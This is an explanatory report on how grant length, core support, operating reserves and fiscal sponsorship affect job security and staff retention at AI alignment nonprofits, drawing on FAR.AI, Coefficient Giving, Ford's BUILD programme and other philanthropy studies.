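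Even that might be too optimistic, because funders tend to review bigger commitments more closely. If each three-year grant took 50% longer to review than a two-year grant, the saving would disappear. Before the recent changes, Coefficient expected complex and multi-year commitments to take longer than a typical investigation. This is some evidence that longer grants take more work to review, although the estimate is in calendar months rather than staff hours and groups long grants with complicated ones.

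Growing nonprofits also ask for more money before their grants end. FAR.AI got new grants only months after earlier ones, and a longer term probably wouldn't have changed that. Any hours saved might not go to renewals. Muehlhauser expected his team's new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and creating new organisations.

Longer grants probably wouldn't shorten the queue much, but they would make waiting in it less risky. If a renewal takes six months longer than expected, a nonprofit with three months of money left may have to lay people off, while one with two years left can carry on.

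### Longer promises with a way out

A funder can promise money for longer and still keep the right to stop. There are several ways to write such a contract:

- **Notice clause.** Montgomery suggested long grants that either side could end with a set period of notice. Austin was interested in monthly grants that continue by default, which is much the same thing with a very short notice period.
- **Milestone payments.** Hazell notes that a grantmaker can make the second half of a grant depend on the team reaching certain milestones.
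- **Tapering final year.** A commenter in Carey's thread proposed that a funder giving $1 million one year should automatically give $200,000 the next, so that a nonprofit always has money to wind down. Simply Secure's *Funding Process* similarly advises funders to specify a "ramp down" period. Coefficient's farm animal team is more generous: according to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, it often gives a one-year exit grant at the full rate, but doesn't guarantee it.
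- **Rolling renewal.** The funder starts by promising three years, and each successful yearly review adds another.

The table shows how many months of full payroll are left if the funder first loses confidence at month 12 or month 30. It assumes six months' notice and a milestone at month 18. With a taper, the funder can stop at any yearly review but then pays for a reduced final year.

| Contract | Months left at month 12 | Months left at month 30 |
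|---|---|---|
| One-year grants | 0 | 6 |
| Two-year grants, no exit | 12 | 18 |
| Three-year grant, no exit | 24 | 6 |
| Three years with six months' notice | 6 | 6 |
| Three years with a milestone | 6 if missed, 24 if met | 6 |
| Three years with a final year at 20% | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Three years with a final year at 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Rolling three years | 24 | 30 |

An engineer may get more or less than this, because the director decides how to use the money. If the final year is funded at 20%, the director could pay everyone for another 2.4 months, or one engineer in five for the whole year.

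Each month of security in the table is a month that the funder keeps paying for a team after losing confidence in it. For a team that costs $1 million a year, six months' notice costs $500,000, and the 24 months left under a rolling grant cost $2 million. But the funder only pays this for teams it gives up on.

At month 12, an engineer on a three-year grant that can be ended with six months' notice has six months of guaranteed funding, half as much as an engineer on an ordinary two-year grant. A funder that switched from two-year grants to three-year grants of this type could announce longer grants even though its grantees' jobs had become less secure. The notice period would have to be at least a year to match the two-year grant at month 12.

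Milestones protect a team that is doing well from a funder that changes its strategy, but they are hard to write for research. If FAR.AI had to show that training against a lie detector makes a model honest, it could run an excellent experiment, find that the training doesn't work, and lose half its grant. A fairer milestone would be to run the experiment and publish the result.

Rolling renewal gives engineers the most security, because they always have at least two years of funding ahead as long as the funder is satisfied. But it requires reviewing every grantee every year, so a team with 100 nonprofits would do 100 reviews a year instead of 33. Coefficient could manage this only if the reviews were short, perhaps as an extension of the check-ins it already does about every six months. A fund that doesn't know next year's income couldn't safely offer rolling renewal.

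All these contracts also depend on the funder being able to pay. A notice clause would not have helped the FTX Future Fund's grantees, who lost their unpaid instalments when the money ran out. Payment up front protects a nonprofit better against that risk, but makes it harder for the funder to end the grant early.

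## Do multi-year and core-support grants keep staff?

Multi-year grants protect an engineer's job by postponing the date when the salary money runs out, and core support lets a director keep the engineer when a project ends early.

### One engineer under four grants

Suppose a nonprofit hires an engineer for a project on lie detectors, and a grant pays the engineer's full cost from the first day. The project might last as long as the grant, or the team might drop it after nine months because its method doesn't work. The table shows how many months of salary the grant provides in each case, assuming the funder won't let the nonprofit spend a restricted grant on anything else.

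| Grant | Project lasts | Project ends after nine months | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, restricted | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
| One year, core | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three years, restricted | 36 | 9 | 22.5 |
| Three years, core | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Compared with a one-year restricted grant, a longer term alone adds an average of 12 months, and core support alone adds 1.5 months. Together they add 25.5 months, because core support also protects the extra two years. If the project fails, a three-year restricted grant gives an engineer no more security than a one-year restricted grant.

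The value of core support depends on how often projects end early. If only one in ten did, core support would add an average of 2.7 months to the three-year grant instead of 13.5. A funder can make a restricted grant almost as safe as core support by agreeing quickly to a new purpose.

But core support also lets a director move money away from an engineer, perhaps to pay a larger computing bill or start a policy team. A restricted grant that names the engineer's post makes that harder, so an engineer whose project is going well might be safer on restricted money.

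### What grantees say about keeping staff

Nobody seems to have tested whether multi-year or core-support grants help alignment nonprofits keep their engineers. The closest evidence comes from nonprofits in other fields, mostly from their directors, who may not know why staff left.

In their 2020 study, Buteau and colleagues asked nonprofit leaders about the benefits of multi-year core support. Sixty-six percent mentioned being able to plan, 30% being able to focus on their work, and 26% being able to invest in staff. Only about 87 of the 212 leaders had received such a grant in the previous year. If the percentages refer to them, as seems likely, about 23 people mentioned staff. That category also included hiring and training, so even fewer may have meant retention.

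One leader in the study said that with only 12 months of guaranteed money, the organisation found it hard to commit to new employees and sometimes offered them temporary positions. This is some evidence that short grants make jobs less secure, but the leader didn't say whether the temporary staff left sooner.

The Ford Foundation, a large American funder of social justice work, paid for that study. It also ran the biggest programme of this kind, Building Institutions and Networks (BUILD), which it says has supported more than 560 organisations in 47 countries since 2016. BUILD's five-year grants combined core support with money for strengthening the organisation, for example its finances, management or personnel systems. Grantees could also get technical help and meet one another.

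The consultancy NIRAS evaluated BUILD twice for Ford. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss et al., 2022) reported that 91% of surveyed grantees said BUILD had helped them retain and develop staff to a large or some extent. The 2021 survey had responses from 124 organisations, 44% of those in the programme.

The second evaluation, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), found that 54% of grantees in the Global South and 38% in the United States said BUILD had helped them invest in retaining and developing staff. These percentages probably count only the answer "to a large extent", so the apparent fall from 91% is probably not a real decline. In the same table, the figures for financial resilience are 67% and 57%, whereas 94% of all respondents said elsewhere in the survey that BUILD had strengthened their finances to a large or some extent.

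The American figure is more relevant for most alignment nonprofits, but it is based on very few organisations. Of the 289 grantees in the second evaluation, 110 gave complete answers. About 42 of those were American, and about 16 of the 42 said BUILD had helped with staff. The question also combined retaining staff with developing them, so a nonprofit that spent its grant on training could have said yes even if it then lost half its trainees.

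Neither evaluation had a comparison group. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues considered one impossible because of how Ford chose grantees and how much the grantees' work varied. They also couldn't systematically identify which grantees had long, flexible grants from other funders. Most of the American grantees interviewed for the first evaluation received more donations during the pandemic, partly because the Black Lives Matter movement drew attention to their work. Some of them might have kept their staff without BUILD.

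The answers may also partly reflect how grantees felt about Ford. Among those that had won a second BUILD grant, 91% said the programme had contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 77% of those still waiting to hear about further funding. Ford may have renewed the grants of the organisations that had done best, or winning a second grant may have led directors to rate the programme more highly.

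The most concrete example of job protection is the Legal Defense Fund, an American civil rights organisation. Its staff told the evaluators that it kept its workforce steady in early 2020, while many other organisations were making cuts, because BUILD had given it reliable income and let it build up a reserve. Donations picked up again that summer, so the grant had to cover only a few bad months. An alignment nonprofit needs the same kind of help when a renewal is late.

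### Better pay through longer grants

The Endeavor Fund offers even longer grants. *This Bay Area Grantmaker's Pushing for Good Nonprofit Jobs* (Wolfe, 2023) reports that the Walter & Elise Haas Fund promised seven San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits $500,000 each a year for seven years, or $24.5 million in total. The money is core support, but the funder encourages grantees to use it to improve jobs.

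Fund the People's *Long-Haul Grantmaking* (2025) is a case study based on interviews with the grantees. Two years into the grants, the grantees reported better pay and benefits, which Fund the People credits with improving staff retention. Leondar-Wright's *The Transformative Power of Many-Year Grants* (2026) reports that most of them also expanded paid leave. At one unionised grantee, an employee received a raise large enough to pay down her student loans and start saving for retirement.

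Leondar-Wright, who works for Fund the People, gives neither the number of interviewees nor a turnover rate in her account of the study. The evidence that retention improved is the grantees' own judgement. Fund the People argues for more spending on nonprofit staff, so it had a reason to hope for this result.

Even exact turnover figures from seven nonprofits would be hard to interpret. Suppose each has 20 employees and a fifth of them normally leave each year, so 28 people leave in total. If 21 left in the year after the grants began, turnover would have fallen by a quarter, but a fall at least that large would happen about one time in six even if the grants had no effect.

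Leondar-Wright argues that a seven-year grant can do far more for jobs than seven one-year grants. *Power re-balance between funders and grantees*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference talk on the same case, similarly attributes nonprofit turnover to one-year grants and public contracts. The Endeavor Fund's results can't test this because the fund had no comparison group that received $500,000 a year through annual renewals. That much money might have improved retention at almost any grant length.

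There is still good reason to think a grant's length matters. Leondar-Wright writes that many nonprofit managers would like to raise pay but fear they won't be able to afford it later. A one-year grant lets a director pay a bonus, while seven years of funding lets them safely offer a permanent raise. So a longer grant could keep an engineer who cares only about pay.

If the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI divided $500,000 a year among the 15 researchers it had at the start of 2026, each would get about $33,000 before payroll taxes. That would close a little over a fifth of the $150,000 gap between a $200,000 salary and the bottom of Anthropic's salary range.

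Even so, a raise of that size would probably do more for retention than the extra security. In the earlier example of 100 engineers, 25 left when companies raised pay by $50,000. A $33,000 raise at the nonprofit would have kept about 17 of them, whereas removing $2,500 worth of insecurity would have kept only about one.

The effects of a grant's length, size and flexibility are also hard to separate in BUILD. Bisiaux and colleagues concluded that flexibility mattered more than size, because organisations with little other unrestricted money valued even a small BUILD grant. But size also mattered. In the later survey, 97% of grantees that received more than 30% of their budget from BUILD said it had contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 78% of those that received less.

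In some interviews for the second evaluation, the interviewers asked grantees what would have happened if their money had been restricted to a programme and renewed every year, with no peer groups or technical help. Because the question changed all these conditions at once, the answers can't show whether a grantee would have missed the five-year term or the freedom to choose how to spend the money.

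The median BUILD grant covered 18% of the grantee's budget. If it covered the same share of payroll at an organisation of 20 people, it would pay fewer than four salaries. The rest would depend on the organisation's other grants, some of which were probably short and restricted. A five-year grant for about a fifth of the budget may therefore have little effect on turnover, even if five-year funding for the whole payroll would have a large one.

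### When a long grant ends

Long grants only help with planning if grantees know what will happen afterwards. In 2021, 25% of BUILD grantees said that uncertainty about future BUILD money had disrupted their planning. By 2024, as more grants neared their end, this had risen to 38%. Ford's internal aim was to discuss the next step at least a year before a grant ended. But in early 2024, 56% of the organisations with grants running from 2019 to 2024 still hadn't heard about the next step.

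Some organisations with five-year BUILD grants from Ford started cutting back on the funded work in year three because they didn't know whether more money would follow. An engineer hired in year two might have expected three more years of support, only to see the director start saving money after one. If Ford had told these organisations at the end of year three whether it would fund them again, they could have used the rest of the grant as planned, even if the answer was no.

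Sekou Siby, the former president of the restaurant workers' organisation ROC United, said that late news about a second grant had made it hard to decide whether to hire. BUILD provided about 20% of ROC United's budget. Another grantee said it had helped to know early on that there would be no second grant. That grantee also had less money to replace, because BUILD provided 10–15% of its budget.

A long grant can also encourage an organisation to hire more people than it can keep. The share of grantees who said growth paid for by BUILD would not be sustainable afterwards rose from 16% in 2021 to 30% in 2024. Several organisations with a second grant told the evaluators that without it they would have had to shrink and lay off staff. It's plausible that five years of extra money had created jobs that depended on more of it, though these organisations were describing a hypothetical to evaluators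 working for their funder.

BUILD itself ended despite its good results. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025) reported that Ford quietly ended the programme as its president, Darren Walker, prepared to hand over to Heather Gerken. Walker explained that this would give his successor a clean slate, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn't*. Gerken supported BUILD and intended to continue it in another form, but an organisation whose grant ended that month could not have known what that form would be.

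### FAR.AI's plan to double its research team

FAR.AI is the clearest example of an alignment nonprofit trying to use long-term funding to make jobs secure. In September 2025, Coefficient Giving gave it a three-year, $28.675 million grant that is restricted, but broad enough to cover the whole technical team. An engineer whose lie detector project failed could probably move to another technical project and stay on the same grant, much as they could with core support.

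Four months later, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI said its new funding would help it attract researchers with "competitive, long-term positions". It wanted to double its team of 15 researchers and build programmes that would outlast single funding cycles.

FAR.AI credited this stability to having several funders and didn't mention the length of any grant. But if its total was only just over $30 million and included the September grant, as it presumably did, about 95% of the money came from Coefficient. Losing Coefficient would therefore be much more serious than the list of five principal supporters suggests. The three-year term may do more for the job security of an engineer at FAR.AI than the other four funders do.

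The grant isn't large enough to pay a team of 30 salaries competitive with Anthropic's. The table shows how many researchers FAR.AI could support if it spent the full grant, roughly $9.6 million a year, on them and each cost twice their salary.

| Average salary | Full cost per researcher | Researchers the grant could support |
|---|---|---|
| $145,000 (middle of FAR.AI's range for research engineers) | $290,000 | 33 |
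| $200,000 (middle of its senior range) | $400,000 | 24 |
| $350,000 (bottom of Anthropic's range) | $700,000 | 14 |

At Anthropic's lowest advertised salary, the grant would not support the 15 researchers FAR.AI already had, and it also has to pay for fellowships, internships and a governance team. Income from other sources could support more researchers, but the director would still have to choose between hiring more people and paying each of them more. FAR.AI's announcement emphasises hiring. A director worried mainly about losing engineers to AI companies might have kept the team at 15 and given everyone a large raise.

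The hiring plan can't show whether longer funding keeps people, because FAR.AI would reach 30 researchers if all 15 stayed and 15 joined, or if seven left and 22 joined. Judging the effect on retention would require knowing how many of the original 15 stayed and how that compared with earlier years. FAR.AI's announcement doesn't give a departure rate, and it came too early to show any effect of the new grant.

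If the grant began in the month it was awarded, it will have about 20 months left when an engineer joins in January 2027. When it ends, FAR.AI may need a renewal that covers twice as many researchers as it had in 2025. The 30% of BUILD grantees who worried about sustaining their growth had a similar problem, and most of them depended on their funder for a much smaller share of their budget.

### Why most foundations still give one-year core support

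*From Belief to Practice* (Smith, 2026), an article on the Center for Effective Philanthropy's blog, reports survey results from Smith's employer, Exponent Philanthropy, an association of mostly small foundations. Of the foundations that took part, 80% gave single-year core support and 32% gave multi-year core support. The multi-year grants averaged nearly $68,000 over three years, compared with about $51,000 for the single-year grants.

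If $68,000 is the total for the three years, as the wording suggests, that is about $23,000 a year, less than half the annual value of a typical one-year grant. It would pay the full cost of an engineer on $200,000 for two months. Longer grants may be smaller because the foundations that give them are smaller, or because they support smaller organisations. But a nonprofit that replaced its one-year grants with three-year ones on these terms would have to cut its payroll.

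Smith thinks the main obstacle to multi-year grants is habit. Foundations set budgets and decide on grants each year, and some boards worry about promising money through an economic downturn. Some foundation staff believe that a longer grant means less oversight, although a funder can ask for yearly updates either way. The Luther I. Replogle Foundation tried multi-year grants in 2007, stopped during the recession, and resumed only years later, with three-year grants for a few trusted partners. Its grantees lost the prospect of long grants when other income was probably hardest to find.

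In 2020, Buteau and colleagues also looked for a major barrier to multi-year core support and did not find one. They concluded that most foundation leaders either felt it didn't fit their approach or hadn't made it a priority. But 29% of nonprofit leaders said foundations don't give it because they lack trust and want to stay in control. Only 20% of the foundation staff who handle grants had received training on which grantees should get multi-year funding.

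Those staff most often based the decision on their existing relationship with the grantee, which 31% mentioned. If alignment funders choose the same way, long core grants will go mostly to organisations they already know well. An engineer at a new nonprofit would then have the least job security, even if its work was just as good.

A funder that chooses more carefully has to spend more time on each grantee. The Haas Fund interviewed candidates for more than four hours in total before choosing seven grantees. It also ended some smaller grants to pay for the new ones. The Endeavor Fund may therefore have improved jobs at seven nonprofits partly at the expense of jobs at others, and a study of only those seven would miss any such losses.

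### Ford's new minimum

In November 2026, a year after ending BUILD, the Ford Foundation announced a rule for all its programmes, under which it will give at least 50% of its programme grant budget as multi-year core support. According to the foundation's full announcement, these grants will last three to five years, and from 2028 another 5% of the budget will go to strengthening organisations. Lake (2026), in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*, reports that Ford expects to grant about $700 million in 2027. Half of that would be about $350 million.

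The rule may not change much for Ford's grantees. In an earlier article on BUILD, the Ford Foundation said that core support had grown from a third of its grant budget in 2015 to 80% in 2022. The 80% includes core grants of any length, so the multi-year share could have been above or below 50%. BUILD grants always lasted five years, but the new minimum is three, so a former BUILD grantee could receive a shorter grant that still complies with the rule.

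Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) points out that the 50% is also a share of the money, not the grants. A funder with $10 million could meet the target with one $5 million core grant and give 50 other organisations $100,000 each for one-year projects. A promise in the Packard Foundation's *2025 Grantee Perception Report* (2025) would prevent this, because at least half of Packard's grants, and 60% of the money, should be multi-year and unrestricted by the third year of an updated initiative.

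Ford's money is unlikely to reach many alignment engineers, since its new strategy concentrates on democracy and inequality. But an alignment funder that copied Ford's rule would face the same problem. Coefficient could meet a 50% target by giving half its AI budget to a few large organisations as multi-year core support, and engineers at small nonprofits could still be paid from one-year project grants.

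## Can reserves or a fiscal sponsor carry engineers between grants?

Longer grants make funding gaps rarer, and an operating reserve can cover the gaps that remain because it is unrestricted money that the nonprofit keeps readily available for shortfalls. A fiscal sponsor (an established charity that receives a project's grants) may employ the engineer, which keeps their contract and health insurance in place between grants, but somebody still has to fund the salary.

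### How many months a reserve covers

The usual measure of a reserve is

months of reserve = liquid unrestricted net assets ÷ monthly costs.

Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. Restricted grants don't count towards the reserve, and neither does equipment, which a nonprofit can't easily turn into cash.

An alignment nonprofit with $8 million of net assets could have a reserve of only $2 million if $5 million is restricted to named projects and $1 million is graphics processors. If it spends $500,000 a month, roughly the full cost of 15 engineers on $200,000 salaries, that reserve would last four months, compared with 16 months if all $8 million were available to spend.

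The Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative Workgroup's *Maintaining Nonprofit Operating Reserves* (2008) recommends reserves of at least three months' costs, measured at the lowest point in the year. The timing matters when most income arrives at once. A nonprofit funded each December might have a year's costs in the bank in January and almost nothing in November.

An engineer with a job offer can use Form 990, a US nonprofit's public tax return, to estimate how many months of expenses its reserves would cover. The estimate is unrestricted net assets minus property and equipment (net of any loans on them), all divided by average monthly expenses. It is only approximate because, according to *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and Their Substitutes*, nonprofits have many kinds of savings, and researchers find it hard to tell from the form how much is operating reserve.

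### How long it takes to save one

A six-month reserve for this nonprofit would be $3 million. With an annual surplus of 5% of its costs, it would save $300,000 a year and take ten years to build the reserve. At that rate, Redwood Research, which was new in 2021, would be about halfway there. Even the three-month minimum would take five years, or five to six by the workgroup's estimate.

Growth makes saving harder, because the same reserve covers fewer months of a larger payroll. If costs grow by a fraction g each year and the nonprofit saves a fraction s of them, the reserve cannot exceed s/g of the coming year's costs. The table uses a 5% surplus.

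| Yearly growth in costs | Months of reserve after ten years | Most it can ever reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | No limit |
| 10% | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A fast-growing alignment nonprofit can't build a useful reserve from small surpluses. FAR.AI planned to double its research team within a year. If its total costs also doubled, any existing reserve would last half as long.

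But a nonprofit whose grants end on different dates may not need six months of its whole budget in reserve. If one late renewal affects four engineers, keeping them for three months costs $400,000, which the nonprofit in the example could save in 16 months. That reserve would carry it through a slow decision, which is the more common problem, but not through the loss of its largest funder.

### Where the money can come from

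A nonprofit can't build a reserve from restricted grants, because it often has to return what it doesn't spend on the named project. Some organisations borrow from restricted money to cover a general deficit. The Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative Workgroup calls this a very serious management problem, because it breaks the organisation's duty to its donors.

So the whole surplus has to come from core support, donations and other unrestricted income. If the nonprofit in the example receives $6.3 million a year and $4.2 million of it is restricted, the $300,000 has to come from the remaining $2.1 million and takes up a seventh of it. If $5.4 million were restricted, the $300,000 would take up a third of the unrestricted money.

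Core support can also come with a spending deadline. A nonprofit can then spend the expiring grant first and save donations that have no deadline. If all its funding has deadlines, it can't build a reserve.

A funder could change this at little cost. *It's Time to End Nonprofits' Hand to Mouth Way of Life*, an opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, suggests letting grantees put interest and unspent grant money into reserves. A nonprofit that filled an engineering post two months late could then keep about $67,000 instead of asking for an extension or returning the money. The funder couldn't spend that money elsewhere, but it had already decided to give it to this organisation.

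The article also recommends that funders require three months of reserves, or a plan to reach them, and not penalize well-run nonprofits for having a surplus.

### When savings look like wealth

Nonprofits have reason to worry about being punished for holding reserves. Calabrese (2018) notes in *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* that people take a negative view of charities that seem to hoard money and expect them to put most of it directly into programmes. Calabrese's earlier paper, *Running on Empty*, suggests that one reason so many nonprofits have no reserves is that others judge them on what they spend. Size wasn't an important predictor of reserves, so a small alignment nonprofit can't assume that it will start saving once it is bigger.

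A funder can have a fair reason to prefer the applicant with less money. If one nonprofit can cover another month of costs and another can cover a year, the same $1 million grant would prevent layoffs at the first and mostly sit in the bank at the second. But if funders always choose this way, nonprofits that save will lose grants to those that don't. If each dollar of savings reduced later grants by 50 cents, the $3 million reserve would take 20 years to build.

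Alignment nonprofits face another argument against saving. Three million dollars would pay for seven and a half engineer-years at $400,000 each, and people who expect very powerful AI within a few years want that work done now. The nonprofit could still use the money to hire engineers later, but they think that may be too late. On the other hand, the donor who questioned Apart Research in 2025 asked why it had no reserve, so at least one alignment donor sees saving as good management.

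The size of alignment nonprofits' reserves is mostly unknown. Lightcone had less than a month of cash in late 2024. Small reserves are common among nonprofits in general. In 2003 tax data, 1,516 of 3,154 nonprofits in Washington, D.C. had less than three months of reserves, including 520 whose reserves were negative.

### Did reserves protect jobs in 2008 and 2020?

The best study of the 2008 crisis measures spending rather than jobs. Calabrese used tax data from 1995 to 2011 to measure how far nonprofits' spending fell below its usual trend in bad years. It fell slightly less at nonprofits with reserves. Six months of reserves would not be enough to keep all spending at its trend, though they might give a nonprofit time to find another solution. Calabrese also found no significant evidence that managers use reserves to raise their own pay, which is a common fear.

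It's hard to infer from this what happens to engineers' jobs. An alignment nonprofit could halve its computing budget and keep everyone, or cut staff and keep its computing budget. Spending can also fall below trend without layoffs. If a nonprofit that usually grows by 20% a year stops hiring for one year, it ends up about 17% below its trend with all its staff still there.

The 2008 recession was also a mild test for nonprofit jobs. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Deconstructing the Not So Great Nonprofit Recession* reports that nonprofit employment grew by 1.5% in 2009, while business employment fell by 6%. Total resources did not fall in most parts of the sector. Jobs there were safe mainly because money kept coming in, and few nonprofits had to rely on reserves.

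The pandemic was much harsher. HBK, an accounting firm, cites an estimate that 1.64 million US nonprofit workers lost their jobs between February and May 2020. Nonprofit Quarterly's *San Diego Survey Reveals Peculiar Character of COVID Nonprofit Budget Worries* (2020) mentions earlier research in which many San Diego organisations had reserves of two months or less. Small reserves were only one cause of the layoffs. Theatres had no audiences however much they had saved, whereas most research engineers could have kept working from home.

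In 2020, a programme in New York that provides clean syringes had to furlough several staff for about a month because state payments had stalled. This was much like a late grant, because the work still needed doing and the money eventually came. A reserve of one month's pay for those people would have kept them at work.

That case comes from interviews in *The effects of COVID-19 on New York State's Drug User Health Hubs*. The other is Fundación Visión, an eye-care charity in Paraguay, which had to stop everything except emergency care for 90 days. It calculated that it could survive for only 90 days if it kept all its staff, so it cut expenses by 80% and suspended work for 94% of staff, according to *The importance of planning in the face of the COVID-19 pandemic*. With expenses cut that far, the same money would last 450 days.

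Fundación Visión kept contributing to the suspended workers' health insurance and arranged food for some families, but its savings did much more to protect the organisation than the employees' pay. An alignment director with six months of money and no news from the funder could make the same choice, laying off half the team in the first month so that the other half could stay for a year. An engineer who asks about the reserve should also ask what the director would use it for.

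### Reserves that funders pay for

A funder can directly help a nonprofit build a reserve. Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience* describes a programme for 37 grantees. Only 17 of them had any reserve, and most of those reserves covered less than three months. Some grantees had to raise up to $125,000 on top of their usual fundraising, which was a lot for the many groups with budgets below $1 million. Those without reserves also had to convince their boards and write rules for managing the money.

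Bridge funding serves a similar purpose, but it is arranged after the problem has appeared. The crowdfunding site Manifund lists $150,000 of bridge funding for Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney. All of it came from a single regrantor, someone donors have given a budget for making grants. It would pay for our $200,000 engineer for four and a half months. But Lyptus couldn't have promised that money to anyone before the regrantor agreed.

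A shared bridge fund could provide such a promise more cheaply than separate reserves. For example, if ten nonprofits each cost $500,000 a month, separate six-month reserves of $3 million each would total $30 million. If each nonprofit has a 10% chance of a six-month funding gap in a given year, a shared fund of $9 million could cover three gaps at once, and the chance of four or more in the same year is only 1.3%.

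The saving depends on the funding gaps being independent. If all ten nonprofits lose funding in the same year, which could easily happen in alignment, the shared fund covers less than a third of what they need.

### Donors whose wealth could fall together

Much of the money that alignment nonprofits hope for comes from the success of AI companies. In September 2026, Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

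Anthropic went public in November. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees may also become large donors, but they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard found that nonprofits weren't counting on the money arriving quickly. If the shares fell by 80%, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, but a nonprofit that had hired based on the higher figure could struggle to pay those employees.

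Existing funders' money may also depend on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people with relevant experience how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude estimated 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have a lot of their wealth in AI. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz funds most of Coefficient's grants. A nonprofit supported by both funders and a few Anthropic employees has more donors than Resolution, but its income may not be much safer.

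Suppose a nonprofit has five funders, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing over two years. The chance of losing all five is one in 100,000 if they decide independently, but one in ten if the same crash would make them all withdraw.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy's assets fell by almost half. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) got about 45% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy. It raised its standard for grants at the end of that year, and it estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in the year. A grantee that saw the fund as its backup in July 2023 was relying on a reserve of $992,871, which covered about one month of the fund's spending.

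One person who answered Chen suggested that a crash might be fine, because funding could be worth much less in that world. Presumably they meant that AI progress would slow and alignment would be less urgent. That may be right for the field, but an engineer who lost their job would still need an income. Valuations could also fall without AI progress slowing, for instance if competition drove prices down.

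The next table shows how long a $3 million reserve would last for the nonprofit with five equal funders and costs of $500,000 a month, if it made no cuts.

| What happens | Monthly shortfall | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One funder stops | $100,000 | 30 months |
| All five halve their grants | $250,000 | 12 months |
| All five cut their grants by 80% | $400,000 | 7.5 months |
| All five stop | $500,000 | 6 months |

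Six months of reserves would therefore more than cover the loss of one funder, and would probably cover a delay like Open Philanthropy's eleven-week pause after FTX collapsed. They would not cover a long slump in funding. If every funder halved its grants for two years, the nonprofit would need $6 million in reserves to keep everyone, which would take 20 years to save from 5% annual surpluses.

No alignment nonprofit is going to save for 20 years. A better protection is to ask for multi-year grants paid up front while donors are rich, since a crash can't reduce money already in the bank. Where the nonprofit keeps its savings also matters. NC State describes research which found that nonprofits relying on investment income were often less resilient in downturns. A reserve held in Anthropic shares would be worth least when donors had least to give, so a nonprofit that receives such shares as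 a gift should probably sell them soon.

A crash would also reduce what engineers could earn elsewhere, because AI companies would hire fewer people and their equity would be much less attractive. Fewer engineers would leave alignment nonprofits by choice, but more would lose their jobs. A reserve would then do little to help a nonprofit compete with industry for engineers, but it could keep the team together until funding recovered.

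### Two kinds of fiscal sponsor

A new alignment group may have neither a reserve nor charitable status. In the United States, many foundations and donors prefer to give to registered charities, so a group without that status often looks for a fiscal sponsor. The two common forms of sponsorship are Model A, in which the sponsor runs the project and employs its staff, and Model C, in which the sponsor only passes on grants to a separate organisation.

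| | Sponsor runs the project | Sponsor passes on grants |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the project | Part of the sponsor | Separate organisation |
| Engineer's employer | Sponsor | The project's own organisation |
| Health insurance and pension | Sponsor's plans | The project must arrange them |
| Who applies for a work visa | Sponsor | The project's own organisation |
| Who is liable if someone sues | Usually the sponsor | Usually the project, though the sponsor must still check how it uses the money |

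A fiscal sponsor commonly charges 5% to 15% of the project's income. At 10%, a $400,000 grant for one engineer becomes $360,000, which pays for 10.8 months of work instead of 12. Without a sponsor, the project would have to pay for its own accounting, payroll and legal advice, so the real loss may be much smaller. For a group of three people, a sponsor may well cost less than hiring an administrator.

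Health insurance is a large part of the attraction in the United States. Harihareswara (2021) announced on a mailing list that the Open Collective Foundation would employ people working on the projects it sponsored. They would get health insurance and could join a retirement plan, all paid for from the project's own budget. Open Source Collective, a separate sponsor for open-source software, made a similar offer two years later. In an announcement that Manojlovic (2023) forwarded to another list, it explained that some programmers would like to spend more time on open-source work but are afraid of losing the benefits of their regular job.

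An engineer at Google might well have the same fear about joining a new alignment group. A sponsor can remove that fear but can't do much about the engineer's Google salary and shares.

A fiscal sponsor that employs the engineer can apply for an H-1B visa, though not every sponsor is exempt from the yearly cap. An engineer who moves to another project under the same sponsor keeps the same employer, so the 60-day grace period after losing a job doesn't begin. The sponsor may still have to update the visa paperwork. US rules require employers to keep paying H-1B workers even when they have no work for them, so a sponsor that can't fund the engineer's salary until the next grant arrives has to end the job rather than keep the engineer on unpaid.

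### How alignment groups use sponsors

Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists a $48,000 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group at the University of California, Berkeley, to hire research engineers. The grant supported two people and was "funded through BERI". BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, is a charity that supports university groups, for example by paying for staff and equipment that a university would be slow to provide. The same list includes $60,000 for a Stanford group, also through BERI.

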